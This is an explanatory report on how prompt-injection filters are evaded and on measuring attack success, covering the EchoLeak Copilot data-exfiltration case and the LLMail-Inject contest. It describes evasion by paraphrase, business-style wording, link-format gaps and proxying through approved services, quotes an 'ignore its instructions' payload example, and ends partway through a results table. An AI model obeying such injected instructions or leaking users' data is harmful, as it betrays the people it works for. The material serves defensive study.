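# How attackers get past signature-based prompt-injection filters, and why defenders aim to lower the odds of success

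## Prompt injection, the filters against it, and how success is counted

Prompt injection, a term that dates from 2022, is text that makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions instead of those of its developer or user. Companies now build language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, into email clients, recruitment software, web browsers and tools for reviewing contracts. These products usually give the model the developer's instructions and the document it is working on as one continuous text, so anyone who can write part of the document can try to add their own instructions. OWASP, a non-profit that ranks software security risks, puts prompt injection first on its list for applications built on language models.

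*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 blog post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), gives a simple example. A recruiter's system gives a model each candidate's CV and instructs it to score whether the CV meets the job's requirements. One candidate has added a line of text, hidden from the recruiter, telling the model to ignore its instructions and approve the CV for interview. The model receives this line along with its instructions and the rest of the CV, and may act on it. The attacker's text, here the hidden line, is called the payload.

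This is indirect prompt injection, because the candidate has no direct access to the recruiter's system and places the payload in content that the system will read. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre's guidance for organisations contrasts this with direct prompt injection, in which the attacker types the payload into the chat. Both differ from jailbreaking, in which users try to get a model to do what its developer has forbidden. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) explains that a jailbreak defeats the developer's intent, while a prompt injection defeats the user's. Many studies of filters test jailbreaks and prompt injections together, so their figures need some care to interpret.

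Some job applicants do hide text in CVs, but it is seldom an instruction of the kind the NCSC describes. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, searched 196,682 CVs from the recruitment firm hireEZ and found hidden text meant to sway the screening in about 1% of them. More than 90% of these cases were hidden keywords, such as lists of skills, with no instruction. By their counts, roughly 140 CVs, fewer than one in a thousand, contained a hidden instruction.

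### How a signature filter works

A signature filter, also called a deny-list or blocklist, blocks text that matches a list of known attack phrases or patterns. *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (2026) describes a typical one. The filter first normalises the text by converting variant characters to a standard form, collapsing extra spaces and decoding passages in common encodings. It then compares the result with a library of signatures, made up of regular expressions (formulas that each describe a family of character strings) and rules that fire when certain keywords appear close together. The signatures cover text that tells the model to drop its instructions, take on a new role or reveal its hidden instructions. Depending on how certain the match is, the filter passes the text on with a warning, replaces the matching passage with a placeholder,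 or blocks the input. Text that matches nothing goes through. In the recruiter's case, the software would extract the CV's text, including the hidden line, and the filter would stop that line if its wording matched a signature.

A pattern list meets the requirements that *The Mirror Design Pattern* (Corll, 2026) sets for the first screen in a system. Because this screen runs on every request, the paper argues, it has to be fast, give the same answer every time, be open to inspection, and offer no way for the text it examines to instruct it. Corll uses this argument to recommend a very simple classifier. A pattern list also deals well with copied attacks. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) credits rule-based detection with high precision on known attack vocabulary, meaning that most of what it flags is an attack.

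Detectors are also measured by their recall, the share of attacks they flag, and their false positive rate, the share of harmless texts they wrongly flag. In *Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions*, Heimann, Taylor and Jacob (2026), of the legal-AI firm Ivo, measured both for a small signature filter on legal contracts. They worry that a counterparty might plant a clause telling an automated reviewer to report, for instance, that the contract promises no level of service. They wrote the filter's five regular expressions from publicly known attack vocabulary before scoring any contract. The filter flagged 0.29% of 683 clean commercial contracts and none of 510 clean contracts from a public collection. It caught two of the nine attack wordings they tried, a recall of 22.2%.

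So it almost never troubled an honest contract, and it missed seven wordings in nine. The reason is general. A signature describes a string of characters, whereas the model responds to what the string means, and no list can hold every string with a given meaning. David C warns against deny-lists on this ground, since there are "infinite ways to rephrase an attack". The changes fall into a few broad classes:

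- Paraphrase keeps the request and replaces the words.
- Another language leaves English patterns with nothing to match, although many models read it perfectly well.
- Altered characters break up the string. Normalisation repairs the alterations that its designer foresaw, and only those.
- Ordinary business language makes the request look like sentences that fill harmless documents.

*ResumeShield* (Barach, 2026) tested paraphrase along with concealment, using synthetic CVs whose payloads contained either documented phrasings or rewordings meant to get around the filter. With all the filters in place, but without a further design step that separates input channels, 16.7% of the attacks still worked. Barach built both the attacks and the defence, so this result is weak evidence of how often a determined outsider would succeed.

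Defenders can lengthen the list to catch more attacks, but each new pattern can only add to the texts the list flags, so recall and the false positive rate may both rise and neither can fall. A signature for one exact sentence adds almost no false positives but catches almost nothing new. A signature loose enough to cover paraphrases, such as one that matches any sentence with "disregard" near "instructions", will also flag an email in which a colleague asks everyone to disregard her earlier instructions about parking.

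*Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines* (2026) reports that a regular-expression filter caught 68.8% of attacks, far more than the filter for contracts did, and flagged 12.9% of harmless texts. It was tested on different material (text for chatbots that look up documents before they answer), so the gap between the two filters doesn't cleanly measure how many more false alarms a longer list causes. Still, most offices would not put up with false alarms on about one in eight harmless texts.

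### Text classifiers, probes and LLM judges

Most products that advertise prompt-injection detection use more than a pattern list. A text classifier is a small model trained on examples to label text as an injection or harmless. It scores each text and flags those above a threshold. According to *Beyond Pattern Matching*, a classifier handles paraphrased attacks better than rules do because it learns from many examples, but it also tends to flag legitimate questions about attacks. The injections it learns from, however, are past attacks. Three of the four detectors that Nasr and colleagues examined were small language models tuned on a mixture of harmless prompts and known attacks (the fourth is proprietary).

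Classifiers seem to share much of the signature filter's weakness. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) ran fifteen of them on several benchmarks, with each threshold set to allow 1% false positives. One, PIGuard, caught 95.1% of the attacks in BIPIA, a collection of injected emails, tables and programming answers. PIGuard had been trained on 1,116 full BIPIA inputs. It caught only 2.1% of the attacks in AgentDojo, which simulates an agent (a language model that can act through tools, for example by sending email) doing office and banking tasks. Liu also found that the text surrounding an attack mattered more than whether PIGuard had seen the attack before. PIGuard was trained on most of the attack strings in a third collection, but as short prompts. When attacks from that collection appeared inside a tool's output, it caught 52.1% of the familiar ones and 55.8% of the unfamiliar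 ones.

The best classifier in Liu's tests, from Horizon Labs, was trained on agent-style inputs and caught 82.2% of AgentDojo's attacks with almost no false alarms. Horizon Labs' detector did much worse when Heimann and colleagues tested it on contracts. It flagged 15.37% of their clean commercial contracts, and at a 1% false positive rate it caught about a third of the attacks.

Heimann and colleagues also tested what the classifiers were reacting to. They wrote 504 sentences that varied an instruction's purpose and wording separately, then compared how often each classifier flagged harmful instructions and harmless ones in the same style. For ten of the eleven classifiers, the two rates differed by less than 14 percentage points. But putting the best-known attack phrase in front of a sentence changed most scores a lot. One classifier reacted almost as strongly to a standard legal opening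 of the kind that begins with "notwithstanding". Reacting to set phrases in this way is very close to what a signature filter does, though the matching is less exact.

A probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes while it processes a text, rather than the text itself. It learns which activations accompany attacks from labelled examples of past texts. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, trained probes on 18 datasets of prompt injections, jailbreaks, harmful requests and harmless text, and scored them by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen attack gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless text (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). One probe's AUC was 0.996 when the test texts came from the same datasets as the training texts, but 0.912 when Fomin held out each dataset in turn and tested on it. Probes therefore partly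 share the weakness of other filters built from past examples, though apparently to a lesser degree.

An LLM judge is a language model prompted to decide whether a text contains an injection. It relies on a description of what counts as an attack, not a list of earlier attacks, so rewording an attack should be less likely to fool it than a signature-based filter. When Claude Opus 4.8 judged contracts, it flagged none of the clean ones and ranked every contract with a planted attack as more suspicious than its clean version. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, with Opus checking the contracts it flagged, caught 90.0% of the attacks, also without a false positive, at less than a sixth of the cost of using Opus throughout.

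Other results are much weaker. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested a smaller open model as judge. It detected indirect attacks much better than two classifiers did (an AUC of 0.909 against 0.42 and 0.62), but it missed 31.2% of direct attacks. In *From Detection to Decision* (2026), which pooled several benchmarks, no method, including the LLM judge, caught more than 12.5% of attacks at a 1% false positive rate. The difference in results is probably due partly to the model's capability and partly to its prompt. Liu found that a judge asked about one kind of attacker's goal overlooks others, and Heimann and colleagues had written their prompt around a clear two-part test of an instruction's target and effect. Corll points out that using a judge also adds a risk, because the judge itself follows instructions and is exposed to the attacker's text.

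### What the rates count

Lowering a classifier's threshold, like lengthening a signature filter's list, raises both recall and false positives. A recall figure therefore means little without the false positive rate at the same threshold, and that rate depends as much on the texts as on the detector. In Liu's tests, one version of a classifier from the firm ProtectAI flagged 0.5% of ordinary web pages but 66.9% of harmless records from simulated customer-service tools.

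Low false positive rates matter because attacks are rare. Zhang and colleagues mixed 100 CVs containing hidden text with 9,900 clean ones and tested three general-purpose detectors on them. One had a recall of 87%, but only 0.9% of the CVs it flagged contained hidden text, so it must have flagged well over nine thousand clean ones. The other two raised fewer false alarms but caught only 5% and 7% of the CVs with hidden text. Most of the hidden text was keywords, which these detectors were not designed to find. Even a detector with a false positive rate of 1% would have flagged 99 clean CVs, about as many as contained hidden text.

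Attack success rate is the share of attacks that achieve the attacker's goal. *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines* approximates it with the share of attacks that a filter misses, but a payload that passes the filter still has to influence the model, and the model's action still has to serve the attacker's goal. Barach uses a stricter and more useful test, counting an attack as successful only when it changes the outcome of the screening.

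A success rate also depends on whether it is counted per attempt or per attacker. If an attacker sends fifty payloads and one works, the rate is 2% per attempt and 100% per attacker. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) shows how easily such counts get mixed up, using an example from jailbreaking, where the same arithmetic applies. An earlier study had reported that one jailbreaking method was better than another, with success rates of 89% and 31%. The first rate in effect counted a harmful request as a success if any of 392 sampled responses succeeded, while the second was based on a single response per request.

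The choice of attacks matters at least as much. A static attack set is a fixed collection of attack texts that testers replay unchanged against a defence. Such a test takes little effort, anyone can repeat it, and it fairly represents an attacker who copies what is already public. In an adaptive attack, the attacker responds to the defence by trying a payload, changing whichever version came closest to working, and trying again. A person or a program can do this. Liu, whose tests were static, calls the resulting detection rates upper bounds because adaptive attacks could lower them.

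Even without an adaptive attacker, a filter's score can drop sharply on newly worded prompts. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) covers filters for harmful requests, a related problem. The model that did best on public test prompts classified 91.0% of them correctly, but only 33.8% of the prompts newly written for the study.

### Repeated attempts

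An attacker who fails can usually try again, at little cost. Let p be the probability that a single attempt succeeds. It fails with probability 1 − p, and if the attempts are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The probability of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^k

In an invented case, each attempt has a 2% chance of success and the attacker makes 50 attempts. The formula gives a chance of at least one success of 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%. If a better filter halves the chance per attempt to 1%, the chance over 50 attempts falls to about 39%, and the attacker needs roughly 100 attempts to get back to 64%. Lowering the odds makes an attack slower and more conspicuous, but it keeps a patient attacker out only if something also limits the number of attempts.

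The formula assumes that attempts are independent, which is often a poor assumption. A signature filter gives the same verdict on the same text every time, so resending a blocked payload fifty times amounts to one attempt, and the formula greatly overestimates the chance of success. It also overestimates success when p is an average over targets with different odds. If half the targets in the invented case can never be breached and each attempt on the other half has a 4% chance of success, the average is still 2%, but at least one of fifty attempts on a randomly chosen target succeeds only about 43% of the time. Chouldechova and colleagues saw this effect in their experiments, where the average success of a single attempt barely changed across most settings while success over 49 attempts rose with the number of targets whose odds were slightly above zero. But an adaptive attacker learns something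 about the defence from each failure, so p rises from one attempt to the next and a forecast based on the first attempt is too low.

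## The Microsoft 365 Copilot vulnerability of 2025, in which an email passed the injection filter

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant inside Outlook, Word, Teams and Microsoft's other office programs. When an employee asks it a question, it searches the employee's mailbox, files and chats for relevant material and passes what it finds to a language model along with the question. Only employees can question Copilot, but an outsider can get text to the model by emailing one of them. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs, the research arm of the security start-up Aim Security, found that a single email could make Copilot send confidential data to a server outside the organisation. They called the vulnerability EchoLeak, and it is listed as CVE-2025-32711 in the CVE catalogue, the public list of known software flaws.

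Adir Gruss, Aim's chief technology officer, said his team spent about three months working out how Copilot functions (Goldman, 2025, *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*). Aim reported the flaw to Microsoft in January. Microsoft tried a fix in April, then found further problems in May. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), an academic case study based on public material, dates the full fix to May. Microsoft made the fix on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. Microsoft and Aim both disclosed the flaw publicly on 11 June. Gruss considered five months very long for a flaw of this kind. He attributed the delay partly to the flaw's novelty, because it took time to find the right teams at Microsoft and explain the problem to them.

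Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10 (critical), while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5 (high). GCVE (2025), a vulnerability database, reproduces both assessments. According to both, an attacker could use a low-complexity attack, remotely and without an account, to expose a great deal of confidential data without any action by the victim. Microsoft's score is higher because it also includes effects beyond the vulnerable component and a small risk to data integrity.

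The researchers who found the attack call it "zero-click" because the employee did not have to open the email or click on anything. The employee still had to ask Copilot something that led it to retrieve the email. The researchers wrote the email so that questions on many ordinary work topics would do this.

No customer is known to have suffered harm. Microsoft told Fortune that its customers were unaffected, Aim knew of no victims, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no exploitation when it assessed the flaw on 14 June. Outsiders can't easily check this, because Copilot runs on Microsoft's servers. But Gruss told Cybersecurity Dive that Copilot's default configuration had left most organisations at risk until shortly before the disclosure.

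EchoLeak was a researchers' demonstration, and Reddy and Gujral go too far when they call it the first real-world exploit of its type. By their own account, Microsoft fixed the vulnerability before anyone was harmed. Willison (2025) describes EchoLeak as an extended variant of attacks that researchers had already shown in about a dozen products. All of these attacks require a system that has access to private data, reads text that an attacker can write, and can send data out. EchoLeak stood out because it needed no click and got past several defences in a widely used product.

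### The layers between the email and the data

Three layers should have stopped the attack. The first was a text classifier meant to keep cross-prompt injection, Microsoft's name for indirect prompt injection, from reaching the model. In *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, the finders' own account, Ravia (2025) explains that the team got past the classifier by wording the instructions as a request to the human recipient, without mentioning an AI system. Ordinary business language like this also defeats signature filters. Ravia attributes the failure to a shortage of realistic training examples, since injections can come in any topic, tone or language. He thinks emails like this one are inherently difficult, though not impossible, to detect.

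The second layer removed links to outside sites from Copilot's answers before the employee could click on them. A web address can carry data, because whoever runs the server sees the whole address that a browser requests. But the format of Copilot's answers allows a link to be written in more than one way, and the layer did not recognise all of them, much as a signature filter misses wordings that are not on its list.

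The third layer limited outgoing requests. Browsers can enforce a content security policy, which lists the addresses from which a page may load material such as images. Microsoft's policy stopped Copilot's page from contacting the researchers' server directly. But it approved many of Microsoft's own services, and the researchers found one that would contact an outside server on the page's behalf. The browser allowed the page's request to that service because its address was approved.

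Copilot's access permissions worked throughout the attack and limited the attacker to what the employee could read. But the employee's own mail, documents and chats were enough to make the attack worthwhile. The researchers also got Copilot to omit the malicious email from its cited sources, which removed a clue that might have alerted the employee.

Aim's team developed this adaptive attack in stages, each time targeting whatever still blocked it. In one early version, the employee had to click a link. In a later one, the employee had to have accepted an invitation to an outside site. The final version required neither action.

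### Independent and correlated failures

Gruss acknowledged that Microsoft had tried to block such an attack at several points in the chain. The usual argument for doing so is that an attack has to get past every layer, so even mediocre layers should add up to a strong defence. The combined defence is weaker if the layers tend to miss the same attacks.

Suppose, to invent an example, that a company has three layers and that each misses 10% of attack emails when tested alone. The company now runs 1,000 attack emails through all three. If the failures are independent, an email that gets past one layer is no more likely than any other to get past the next. The first layer misses 100 emails, the second misses 10 of those, and the third misses 1. The failure rate of the whole chain is the product of the three rates:

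0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or one in a thousand

Now suppose that all three layers miss the same 100 emails, each written as a routine office request. The second and third layers then catch nothing that the first missed, and 100 emails get through instead of 1. Each layer tested alone still misses 10%, so the company has to test the whole chain to find out whether the layers miss the same emails.

The general rule uses conditional probabilities. If A, B and C stand for the first, second and third layers missing an attack, then

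P(all three miss) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

If the layers fail independently, the last two terms are each layer's ordinary miss rate. If their failures overlap, these terms are higher, and in the worst case the chain does no better than its best single layer. A designer can do better than the product of the ordinary miss rates by building the second layer to catch what the first tends to miss.

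Even the favourable calculation, in which one email in a thousand gets through, covers only a batch written in advance, and an attacker isn't restricted to such a batch. Anyone who finds the email that works can send it to every employee of every company with the same defences, and it will get through each time if the layers always treat the same text in the same way. Finding it may also take far fewer than a thousand attempts. With three independent layers, an attacker who learns only whether the whole attack worked needs 1,000 attempts on average. An attacker who can see which layer stopped each attempt can work on the layers one at a time, at about 10 attempts each, or 30 in all, assuming that solutions for the separate layers can be combined. Aim's researchers made progress in roughly this way.

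The EchoLeak layers had no obvious blind spot in common. The classifier read the incoming email, the link filter processed Copilot's answer, and the browser checked addresses. On a random sample of attacks, their failures might have been close to independent, probably more so than those of three classifiers trained on similar data. They failed together because one team designed its attack to get past each of them. Using different kinds of layer still helped, because specialists had to find several weaknesses instead of one. But multiplying the layers' failure rates gives a poor estimate of the risk from people prepared to do that work.

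None of this gives an attack success rate for Copilot. Ravia does not report how many versions of the email failed, or how often an employee's question would have caused Copilot to retrieve the final version. Researchers also rarely publish attacks that fail, so one published success can't show how often attacks succeed. EchoLeak is evidence that an attack could get through all the layers of defense in Copilot, which more than 10,000 businesses had adopted by mid-2024, according to Reddy and Gujral.

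### Microsoft's account of its defences

In July 2025, a month after the disclosure, Microsoft (2025) published a general account of how it defends against indirect prompt injection. Microsoft does not mention EchoLeak in the post, but it distinguishes probabilistic defences, which make an attack less likely to succeed, from deterministic defences, which guarantee that a particular attack will fail even when the system contains a language model whose behaviour nobody can fully predict. Microsoft prefers deterministic defences where they are possible. However, it says that detecting indirect prompt injection deterministically is still an open research problem, so every detector it uses is probabilistic.

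Microsoft sorts its defences into prevention, detection and limiting the impact. For prevention, developers write standing instructions that tell the model how to treat outside text. Microsoft has also developed Spotlighting, which helps the model distinguish outside text from the user's instructions. The application can put random markers around the outside text, insert a special character throughout it, or encode it in a form the model can read. It also tells the model not to obey anything in that text. These measures are probabilistic because the model may still obey instructions in the outside text.

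To detect injections, Microsoft offers Prompt Shields, a classifier that it trains on known injection techniques in several languages and updates as new techniques appear. The next section describes a public contest that tested it. Microsoft writes that its approach "does not rely on our ability to block all prompt injections". It compares the problem to memory errors in software, where engineers don't expect to remove every error, so they add protections that make errors harder to exploit.

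The remaining defences are supposed to prevent harm after an injection has succeeded. Organisations can restrict which documents Copilot may use and stop it from summarising files with certain labels. Microsoft also blocks known ways of getting data out. After security researcher Johann Rehberger reported that an attacker could leak data through images in Copilot's answers, Microsoft blocked that method and looked for related ones, including certain untrusted links. Where a risk remains, the user has to approve the action. For example, Copilot can draft an email in Outlook, but the user must send it.

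EchoLeak complicates the preference for deterministic defences. The browser's list of approved addresses was a fixed rule, and the link filter appears to have been one too. The link filter failed because it didn't cover every kind of link, and the browser's list failed because it included a service that could pass requests on. A deterministic defence guarantees only what its rule covers, and people can easily overestimate that coverage. But once someone finds a gap in a rule, engineers can close it and check that it stays closed, whereas a classifier retrained on the EchoLeak email might still miss the next rewording.

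User approval in the form Microsoft describes wouldn't have helped, because the data left when the browser loaded an image, which users aren't asked to approve. Reddy and Gujral suggest asking users for consent before Copilot contacts an outside address, and keeping emails from unknown outside senders out of answers about internal projects. The second measure is one of the designs that limit damage even when an injection succeeds, but it would sometimes make Copilot ignore a relevant email. Their assessment of which measures would have worked is theoretical, since they ran no experiments.

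Researchers have since found other ways to get data out of Copilot. In 2026 the security firm Varonis disclosed SearchLeak, which combined a prompt injection with two conventional web vulnerabilities and needed one click from the victim. Taler, writing for Varonis, notes that each weakness might have seemed manageable on its own. Microsoft has fixed SearchLeak, and ThaiCERT's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click* mentions no reports of active exploitation. According to an AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Vulnerability Exposed Sensitive Data via AI Prompt Injection* (2026), in August Microsoft patched another flaw found by Varonis, which let an attacker extract data through a specially made web address.

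Microsoft has also added a filter to Defender for Office 365, its email security product. In July 2026 Microsoft (2026) told administrators that the filter would detect prompt injections in email and automatically quarantine those it was most confident about. *Microsoft Defender for Office 365 Blocks Prompt Injections* (Office 365 IT Pros, 2026) explains that the filter runs before a message reaches the mailbox, where an assistant could read it, and treats an injection like a high-confidence phishing attempt. This should stop many copied attacks earlier. But the new filter, like the classifier that EchoLeak got past, judges an email by its content, so a message that reads like an ordinary request to a colleague could well get past both. Customers would need to know how many attacks do so, since multiplying the separate miss rates could make the combination look much safer than it is.

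## The LLMail-Inject contest, in which 839 people attacked a guarded email assistant

Aim's researchers described the email that got through Copilot's defences, but not how many earlier versions had failed. A public contest called LLMail-Inject recorded every attempt against a similar target. Between December 2024 and April 2025, 839 people made 461,640 attempts to get a simulated email assistant to do something its user had not asked for. Microsoft organised the contest with researchers from the Institute of Science and Technology Austria and ETH Zurich. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) analyses the attempts, which included 208,095 distinct submissions.

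### How the contest worked

The assistant could read a fictional employee's mailbox and send email on the employee's behalf. Each contestant played an outsider who could only send the employee an email. In an example from Microsoft's *Announcing the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge (LLMail-Inject)* (2024), the employee asked for a summary of the latest emails about a project, and the software retrieved emails that seemed relevant and passed them to a language model. The contestant tried to make the model use one of its tools in a way the organisers had specified.

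An attempt counted as a full success only if it met four conditions:

- The software retrieved the contestant's email.
- The defence did not detect the email as an attack.
- The model called the tool.
- The call contained the right arguments, meaning the details that the tool needs, such as an address to write to.

After each attempt, contestants learned which conditions they had met. They also knew which defence they faced, so they could adapt their emails to it. They could not read the assistant's reply. The winner of the first phase told the organisers that he would have liked to read it, because a real attacker "would test on their own accounts first".

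Contestants in the first phase faced 40 combinations of four scenarios, five defence set-ups and two models. The scenarios differed in how many emails the model received, where the contestant's email appeared among them, whether the software retrieved it automatically, and whether the contestant had to extract data from the mailbox. The models, both fairly small even at the time, were Microsoft's open model Phi-3-medium and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, which OpenAI had trained to give the developer's and user's instructions priority over instructions in other text.

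Contestants could submit emails by hand or through a program, at a limited rate. The organisers offered $10,000 in prizes and gave extra points for beating a combination early or beating one that few other teams had. They planned to end the first phase on 20 January 2025 but reserved the right to extend it if at least a tenth of the combinations had each been beaten by fewer than four teams. It ran into February. A second phase began on 13 March, with stronger defences, two of the original scenarios and $6,000 in prizes.

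### The defences

Three of the defences tried to detect attacks. Prompt Shields, the Microsoft classifier described in the previous section, checked the email's text. An LLM judge did the same, using a prompt instead of special training.

The third detector, TaskTracker, is a probe that looks for a change in what the model is doing. It records the model's internal activations after the model has read the user's request, and again after it has read the retrieved emails. It subtracts the first activations from the second and gives the difference to a linear classifier, which multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results. A high total suggests that the emails have moved the model away from the user's task. TaskTracker can therefore detect an attack without recognising its wording, but it has to be trained on examples of such changes, and a new kind of attack might produce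 a different change.

Spotlighting, the fourth defence, does not try to detect anything. As the previous section explained, the application marks the outside text and tells the model not to obey it. The three ways of marking the text have different strengths and weaknesses:

- Markers around the text are the simplest, but the model has to keep track of the boundary, and an attacker who knows the marker can imitate it. A marker chosen at random for each request is harder to imitate.
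- With a special token before every token of the outside text (a token is a word or piece of a word), even a sentence deep inside a long email carries the mark.
- Encoding the text, for example in base64, which turns it into a string of letters, digits and a few symbols, makes an attacker's instruction look nothing like the developer's. But the model has to decode the email accurately to summarise it, so this version suits only models that can do so.

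Hines and colleagues proposed Spotlighting in 2024 and reported that it cut attack success from over 50% to below 2%, according to *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* (2026). They also warned that attackers who knew a fixed marking scheme could spoof it. Nasr and colleagues later defeated Spotlighting with adaptive attacks, as the next section explains.

The fifth set-up combined all four defences, so a single email had to get past every detector and also work on a model that had been instructed to ignore it.

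### Success per attempt and per team

Teams made 370,724 submissions in the first phase. About 3,000 of those submissions met all four conditions for a successful attack, a success rate of 0.8% per attempt.

The rates per team look very different. On level 4, one of the four scenarios, 60% of teams beat the text classifier when it guarded GPT-4o-mini, and 16.6% beat all the defences combined. Microsoft's *Announcing the winners of the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge (LLMail-Inject)* (2025) reports that, of the top four teams, two beat 36 of the 40 combinations and two beat 35. The overall winner worked alone, as did another of the four, who said that the contest did not require much specialist knowledge and that he had approached it like a puzzle.

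A rough calculation shows how both kinds of rate can be true. Microsoft counted 224 teams in the first phase, so the average team made about 1,655 submissions, or 41 for each combination if it spread them evenly. Suppose that every attempt had the same independent 0.8% chance of success. The chance that a team would beat a given combination would then be

1 − (1 − 0.0081)^41 ≈ 0.28, or 28%

The real teams did much better than the simple model predicts against the classifier on level 4, and worse against the combined defences. They didn't spread their attempts evenly, their skill varied, and they learned from their failures. Still, under the simple model, a success rate of less than 1% per attempt is enough for more than a quarter of teams to succeed.

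The number of attempts teams needed is a better measure of how well each defence worked. On average, teams made 89 attempts before their first success against the classifier and 506 against the LLM judge. If the chance of success had been constant, these averages would correspond to about 1.1% and 0.2% per attempt. The averages leave out teams that never succeeded, so they make both defences look easier to beat than they were. A few very persistent teams could also have raised either average considerably. Still, the average for the judge was nearly six times as high, which suggests that attackers had to work much harder to beat it.

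Whether 506 attempts would deter a real attacker depends on where the attempts take place. An employee who received hundreds of strange emails from one sender would probably report them, and a mail system could block the sender early on. But as the winner's remark about testing on one's own account suggests, an attacker who can buy the same assistant could make those attempts privately and send the victim only the email that works. Limiting emails to the victim wouldn't stop these tests, so the vendor would have to detect them on the attacker's account.

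### A blocklist that covers paraphrases

For the second phase, the organisers turned the successful attacks from the first into a blocklist. Unlike an ordinary signature filter, the blocklist also had to stop paraphrases, so it needed a measure of how similar a new email was to an earlier attack and a threshold for blocking it. Choosing the threshold involves the same trade-off as loosening a signature.

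The organisers set the thresholds by conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses a set of known examples to choose a threshold with a predictable error rate. Suppose, to invent a case, that a designer has one earlier attack and 99 paraphrases of it. The procedure is as follows:

1. Measure the distance between each paraphrase and the original attack, so that a small distance means a close match.
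2. Sort the 99 distances from smallest to largest.
3. Set the threshold at the 90th distance in the list.
4. Block any new email whose distance from the attack is no greater than the threshold.

If someone produces one more paraphrase in the same way as the others, there are 100 in total, and the new one is equally likely to take any place in the order from closest to most distant. The list catches it if it takes one of the first 90 places, which has a probability of 90%. This holds however the distances are distributed, which makes the method attractive for text, where nobody knows the distribution. A designer who cares more about false alarms can instead calibrate on harmless emails and choose a threshold that flags few of them.

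The guarantee applies only if the new paraphrase is produced in the same way as the first 99. A contestant who knows about the list and tries to avoid it breaks this condition by looking for wording that is far from every attack on the list, so the 90% in the example is no longer a valid estimate. Conformal prediction still gives the defender a principled threshold against copying and casual rewording, which is better than guessing.

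Nobody can tell how much the blocklist helped in the contest, because the organisers changed several other things at the same time. According to Microsoft, in the second phase they cleaned the input before processing it, gave the judge a new prompt, used the latest version of Prompt Shields and moved TaskTracker to newer models. They also rewrote the system prompt and the user's question to discourage the model from following instructions in emails. To measure the blocklist's effect, they would have needed to run the same emails with and without it while keeping everything else fixed. Even that test would miss part of the effect, since contestants who knew about the list had no reason to resubmit old attacks.

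Despite the upgrade, the text classifier's recall, the share of attacks it caught, fell from 60–68% in the first phase to 43–49% in the second. The newer version wasn't necessarily worse, because the contestants had also changed their attacks, and the blocklist gave them a strong reason to abandon wording that had worked before. If blocking familiar attacks leaves a harder set for the next layer, recall should drop, though the contest results can't prove that this was the cause.

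### The combined defences in the second phase

No contestant beat the combined defences on GPT-4o-mini in the second phase. This was the defenders' best result in the contest, and it deserves some weight because the contestants knew the defences and had an incentive to break them.

A run of failures puts a limit on the chance of success but can't show that it is zero. Suppose, for illustration, that contestants made 10,000 independent attempts at this combination and all of them failed. If each attempt had a probability p of succeeding, the chance of that outcome would be (1 − p)^10,000, which drops to 5% when p is about 0.0003. A success rate of up to 0.03% per attempt would therefore remain plausible. The whole second phase had about 91,000 submissions, spread over several combinations. The calculation also assumes that p stays the same, but one contestant with a new idea could have raised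 it suddenly, and attackers outside the contest can have more time to find one. Aim's team spent about three months studying Copilot, longer than the second phase lasted.

An experiment in *Confidently Wrong* suggests why different kinds of detector might work well together. Biswas took about 210 malicious texts and added a passage addressed to the LLM judge, urging it to pass them. The judge then missed 31 attacks it had previously caught and caught 10 it had missed. Two text classifiers each caught more than a hundred additional attacks, because the passage was full of words they associate with injections. In this experiment, the same passage that made the judge miss more attacks helped the classifiers catch more, which is better for the defender than if the detectors failed independently.

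Combining detectors also adds false alarms. If any detector can block an email on its own, the combination blocks every harmless email that at least one of them flags. Its false positive rate is therefore at least as high as the highest individual rate, and could be as high as the sum of all the rates. Researchers disagree about whether combined detectors would still work against stronger attackers, a dispute covered in the next section.

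### Whether evasion weakens an attack

An attack email has to get past the detector and also get the model to follow its instructions, and these aims may conflict. A model can easily follow a blunt command, but a filter can easily recognise one. If the attacker disguises the command as polite business correspondence, the filter may pass it, but the model may also miss the command and do nothing. If this happened often, a filter would be more useful than its recall suggests, because most of the attacks it missed would fail anyway.

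The contest's records appear to support this idea. Counts published by Abdelnabi and colleagues imply that the model called the tool in about 19% of the submissions that a defence detected, but in only about 4% of those that no defence detected. Suppose that a classifier with 60% recall screens 1,000 attack emails. At those rates, 114 of the 600 emails it catches would have triggered the tool, compared with 16 of the 400 it misses. The classifier therefore misses 40% of all the attacks, but only about 12% (16 of 130) of those that would trigger the tool.

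Biswas studied the same question and found no such advantage. He placed 210 injections from the BIPIA collection in emails or tables and ran three text classifiers on them. Separately, he asked two open models, Qwen2.5-7B and the smaller Qwen2.5-3B, to summarise the same documents, and checked whether they followed the injected instructions. The models had no defence apart from the classifiers, so the test showed what would happen if an attack got through. The attacks succeeded 41% of the time on the larger model and 43% on the smaller one.

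For the two larger classifiers, missed and caught attacks worked about equally often:

| Classifier | Model attacked | Success among missed attacks | Success among caught attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI-v2 | Qwen2.5-7B | 38% | 46% |
| ProtectAI-v2 | Qwen2.5-3B | 43% | 43% |
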